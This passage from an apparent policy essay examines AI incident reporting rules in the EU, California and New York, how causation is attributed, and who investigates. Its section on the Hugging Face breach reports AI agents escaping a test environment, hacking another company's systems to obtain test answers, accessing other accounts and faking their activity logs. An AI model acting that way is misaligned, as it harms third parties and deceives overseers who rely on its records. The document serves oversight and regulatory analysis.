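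Better attribution can also reduce how much a victim collects. Kysar and Soparkar explain that many American courts impose joint and several liability, or make the defendants prove their own shares, when nobody can feasibly separate their contributions to pollution. Studies that trace emissions to individual companies make separation look feasible, so a court could use them to limit each company's liability to its own share. An AI developer might likewise use detailed logs and replays to argue that it should pay only for its model's part in an incident. Under the EU's directive, that evidence would not reduce what a liable developer owes the victim, but it could affect how much the developer recovers from other liable parties.

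## Using causal findings in incident reporting and oversight

A regulator may need to hear about an incident within days, before anyone has replayed the system or counted comparable cases, whereas a court usually judges it years later, after both sides have hired experts. Reporting laws therefore require much less evidence of causation than a lawsuit does. However, American state reporting laws leave out most AI incidents because they cover only very severe harm.

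### How much causation triggers a report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers (roughly, developers) of high-risk systems, such as CV-screening tools. According to the text in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), a provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and a serious incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The Act gives no number, but this threshold seems lower than the 50% that a plaintiff has to exceed. The final deadline runs from when the provider learns of the incident, so a slow investigation doesn't extend it.

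The provider may file an incomplete first report but must then investigate, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The hospital's dosing tool would probably count as a medical device, and for medical devices Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights. The developer would therefore report the overdose under the EU's medical-device rules, which have a similar causal test.

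Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* distinguishes Article 73 from a separate duty for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can choose to sign, sets out the details. Even a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm can start the reporting period, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company must describe the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, and keep its documentation for at least five years.

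California's SB 53 asks for far less. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that the developer of a frontier model (one trained with a very large amount of computing power) must report:

- unauthorised access to the model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of the model that causes death or injury
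- deception by the model to evade its developer's controls, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which the model would "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't define a material contribution, but the phrase resembles "contributing cause" and might cover a model that was one of several sufficient causes. The law therefore requires a fairly modest causal contribution to a very large harm. If a frontier model's bad advice led to overdoses in 40 patients, the incident would be too small to meet the definition.

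New York's RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident in the same words. The reporting deadline can run from when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). The developer can still argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026). Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

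| Rule | Start date | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, on the original timetable | At most 15 days after learning of the incident |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief |

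The first date needs checking for each product, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. Both state laws also require a developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, OpenAI later reported that the agents had also accessed four accounts at other services.

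*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies California's definition of a reportable incident to the breach. Three of the definition's four categories require kinds of actual harm that didn't occur, so only the fourth, deception, could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to elicit what they did. They found it hardest to argue that the breach demonstrated a materially increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

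California reached the same result. At a hearing on 10 August, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation in which METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This finding makes deception easier to establish, although the third condition is still doubtful. It also illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main complaint, that officials may need an investigation to know whether an incident was reportable.

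A much wider reporting duty than the one in SB 53 would be easy to meet, because a report needs little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement". The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company, and some limit is reasonable, since large numbers of trivial reports wouldn't be useful.

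OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The EU's rules for general-purpose models cover incidents including cyberattacks. But GovAI points out that the rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law. In November California published recommendations, which aren't law yet. They include wider incident reporting, mandatory outside testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

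### GovAI's seven recommendations

The GovAI brief recommends that lawmakers

1. require reports of near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases;
4. require more reliable ways to trace actions to particular agents;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours for candid, early reports;
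7. require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons.

Preserving data would probably improve causal attribution more than any other measure, because every method of estimating an AI system's contribution depends on records. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but no other records, such as logs or old versions of models. Incidents can go undiscovered for months. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered an incident from January that its first search had missed. If it had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the incident.

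Keeping every conversation for years would be bad for privacy, and some customers pay for a service that stores nothing. A reasonable compromise might be a short default retention period for ordinary use, a long one for internal tests, and an automatic hold on anything a monitor flags or a user complains about. The hold should also cover the model version, or nobody will be able to replay the incident.

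A company under attack from an AI agent needs to know whose agent it is before it can ask anyone to save the logs. The developer needs to know what each of its agents did. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 700 of the developer's agents took part. An investigator can't draw the causal map without a reliable identifier for each agent, although identifiers don't measure anyone's contribution.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines *near misses* as events that could have caused harm but didn't. Counting them can make estimates much more precise. The hospital's attributable fraction was very uncertain because it was based on only 12 overdoses with the tool and 3 without it on short-staffed nights. If staff catch 19 of every 20 seriously wrong orders, the hospital has 240 wrong orders to count with the tool and 60 without it. The fraction is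 still 0.75, but its 95% confidence interval narrows to roughly 0.67 to 0.81.

Near misses are a fair measure of a tool's harm only if staff catch the same share of errors with the tool as without it. If pharmacists trust the tool and check its orders less carefully, near misses will understate how much harm it does. Near misses are also the easiest events to leave unreported.

Requiring fixes and checking on them helps with attribution because a fix is also an experiment. If the developer caps the tool's doses and overdoses on short-staffed nights fall from 12 to 6 per 100,000 orders, the hospital can estimate p0 for the capped tool from observed data. It should change the cap and the staffing at different times so that it can tell which one helped.

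### Who investigates

A company can review its own incidents quickly and has the best access. Anthropic, for example, could retrain a model to test one explanation for its behaviour. But a company may prefer explanations that are easy to act on. Anthropic's September correction of its July account made its models look worse, which is a good sign, but no outsider could have forced the company to issue it.

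Outside investigators are more credible if they can choose what to examine. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to examining 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The two organizations also agreed not to examine how well the relevant safeguards had worked, or how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and fixed the problems. An investigation's findings can't include causes outside its scope, so someone who read only METR and Redwood's report might blame the agents for most of the incident because the investigators weren't allowed to examine management's role.

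METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents is broader. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. In both cases, though, the company under investigation had to agree to the terms.

A permanent investigative body can examine an incident without being invited. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence and decides for itself how far back to trace the causes. In the Tempe crash, it traced them to Uber's safety culture and Arizona's regulators. Manufacturers and operators supply engineers to help establish the facts, but the board writes the analysis. It can recommend fixes but can't order them.

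Copying this for AI would be hard for at least two reasons. Crash investigators can examine wreckage that stays more or less as it fell, but AI investigators would have to run replays on a model that the developer owns, hosts and keeps updating. AI incidents are also likely to be far more numerous than air crashes, so the body would need a rule for choosing which to investigate, and GovAI's phrase "sufficiently serious" doesn't provide one. I would choose cases partly by how much investigators could learn, since they may learn more from a near miss with complete logs than from a disaster with none.

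### Candour and evidence

A company that reports an incident candidly gives prosecutors and plaintiffs information they can use against it. California's attorney general announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack after the company disclosed it. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. A safe harbour is meant to correct this by protecting companies from some of the consequences of reporting.

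In a long-running American program, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The same boundary seems sensible for AI. Protecting reports of near misses deprives no victim of compensation, and the regulator might otherwise never hear of them.

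The case for protection is weaker once someone has been harmed. The hospital's patient may have no evidence except what the developer holds. A developer could also rush to report an incident that was about to become public, and so shield evidence it would otherwise have had to hand over. If the protection covered recklessness, it would weaken the incentive to prevent harm.

Much of this disagreement depends on what a safe harbour protects the company from:

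- Waiving a regulator's fine costs the patient nothing.
- Keeping the company's written analysis out of court costs her something, but she can hire her own expert if she has the logs.
- Keeping the logs out of court could end her claim.

The transport board's rule is close to the second option. It bars the board's reports from damages suits but leaves the recorded facts available. For AI, the rule should also count the raw results of the developer's replays as facts, even if the developer's interpretation of them stays protected. If the model version no longer exists, those replays may be the only ones ever run.

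Current law only partly protects reports from disclosure. California and New York exempt them from public-records requests, so the patient couldn't get a copy from the state that way. But *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (Public.Law, 2026) also preserves existing rights and remedies, which suggests she could still seek the underlying records through a court.

### Acting on many weak cases

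A regulator can often establish that a type of system causes harm without proving that it caused any particular case. Suppose 20 similar hospitals each have figures for 100,000 orders with the dosing tool and 100,000 without it, all on fully staffed nights. A typical hospital sees 4 overdoses with the tool and 2 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all 20 hospitals, there are 80 overdoses with the tool and 40 without it. The attributable fraction is 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.66, which makes chance an implausible explanation.

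The regulator can now conclude that around 40 of the 80 overdoses would not have happened without the tool, or more if the tool also prevents some overdoses. None of the 80 patients could win on these rates alone in a court that requires a probability of causation above 50%. But the regulator can require a cap on doses without knowing which of the overdoses the tool caused.

Pooling the hospitals' data reduces random error but does not correct bias. If doctors in all 20 hospitals use the tool mainly for difficult orders, the pooled figure will look precise but be wrong. The hospitals also have to use the same version of the tool, define an overdose in the same way and count their orders.

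When nobody knows how many people used a product, drug regulators compare the share of its reports that mention a particular harm with the share for similar products. If tenfold errors made up 30% of the reports about one dosing tool and 5% of those about its competitors, the difference would be a good reason to investigate, though it wouldn't give p1 or p0.

Road-safety regulators already act on patterns of this kind. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention, after the federal regulator reviewed hundreds of crashes. Tesla didn't accept the regulator's analysis but made the change, 20 months before the jury's verdict in *Benavides*.

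The new state laws are poorly suited to pooling incident reports. From 2027 California will publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders won't be able to compare systems. The state could compare them internally if it received enough reports. States could also combine their reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that they exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

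### Selective reporting and convenient causes

Uneven reporting can create an apparent effect or hide a real one. If the 20 hospitals reported every overdose that involved the new tool but only half of the other overdoses, they would report 80 with the tool and 20 without it, and the attributable fraction would appear to be 0.75 instead of 0.50. Developers have an incentive to underreport incidents that involve their own systems. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, which the company had not disclosed.

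Counting incidents per company can also penalize the company that searches most thoroughly. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no further cases as severe. A competitor that searched a thousandth as many transcripts might report no incidents and appear safer. Regulators should therefore ask how each company searched, and how much, before they compare totals.

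Blaming the configuration by default is harder to spot, because the configuration usually is a cause. It was one in Anthropic's four incidents, although the models' behaviour mattered too. That explanation is also convenient for a company, which can correct a setting quickly without casting doubt on its product. Blaming the model by default would have been no better in those incidents, because the same outside partner had built all four test environments and would have passed the fault on to its next customer.
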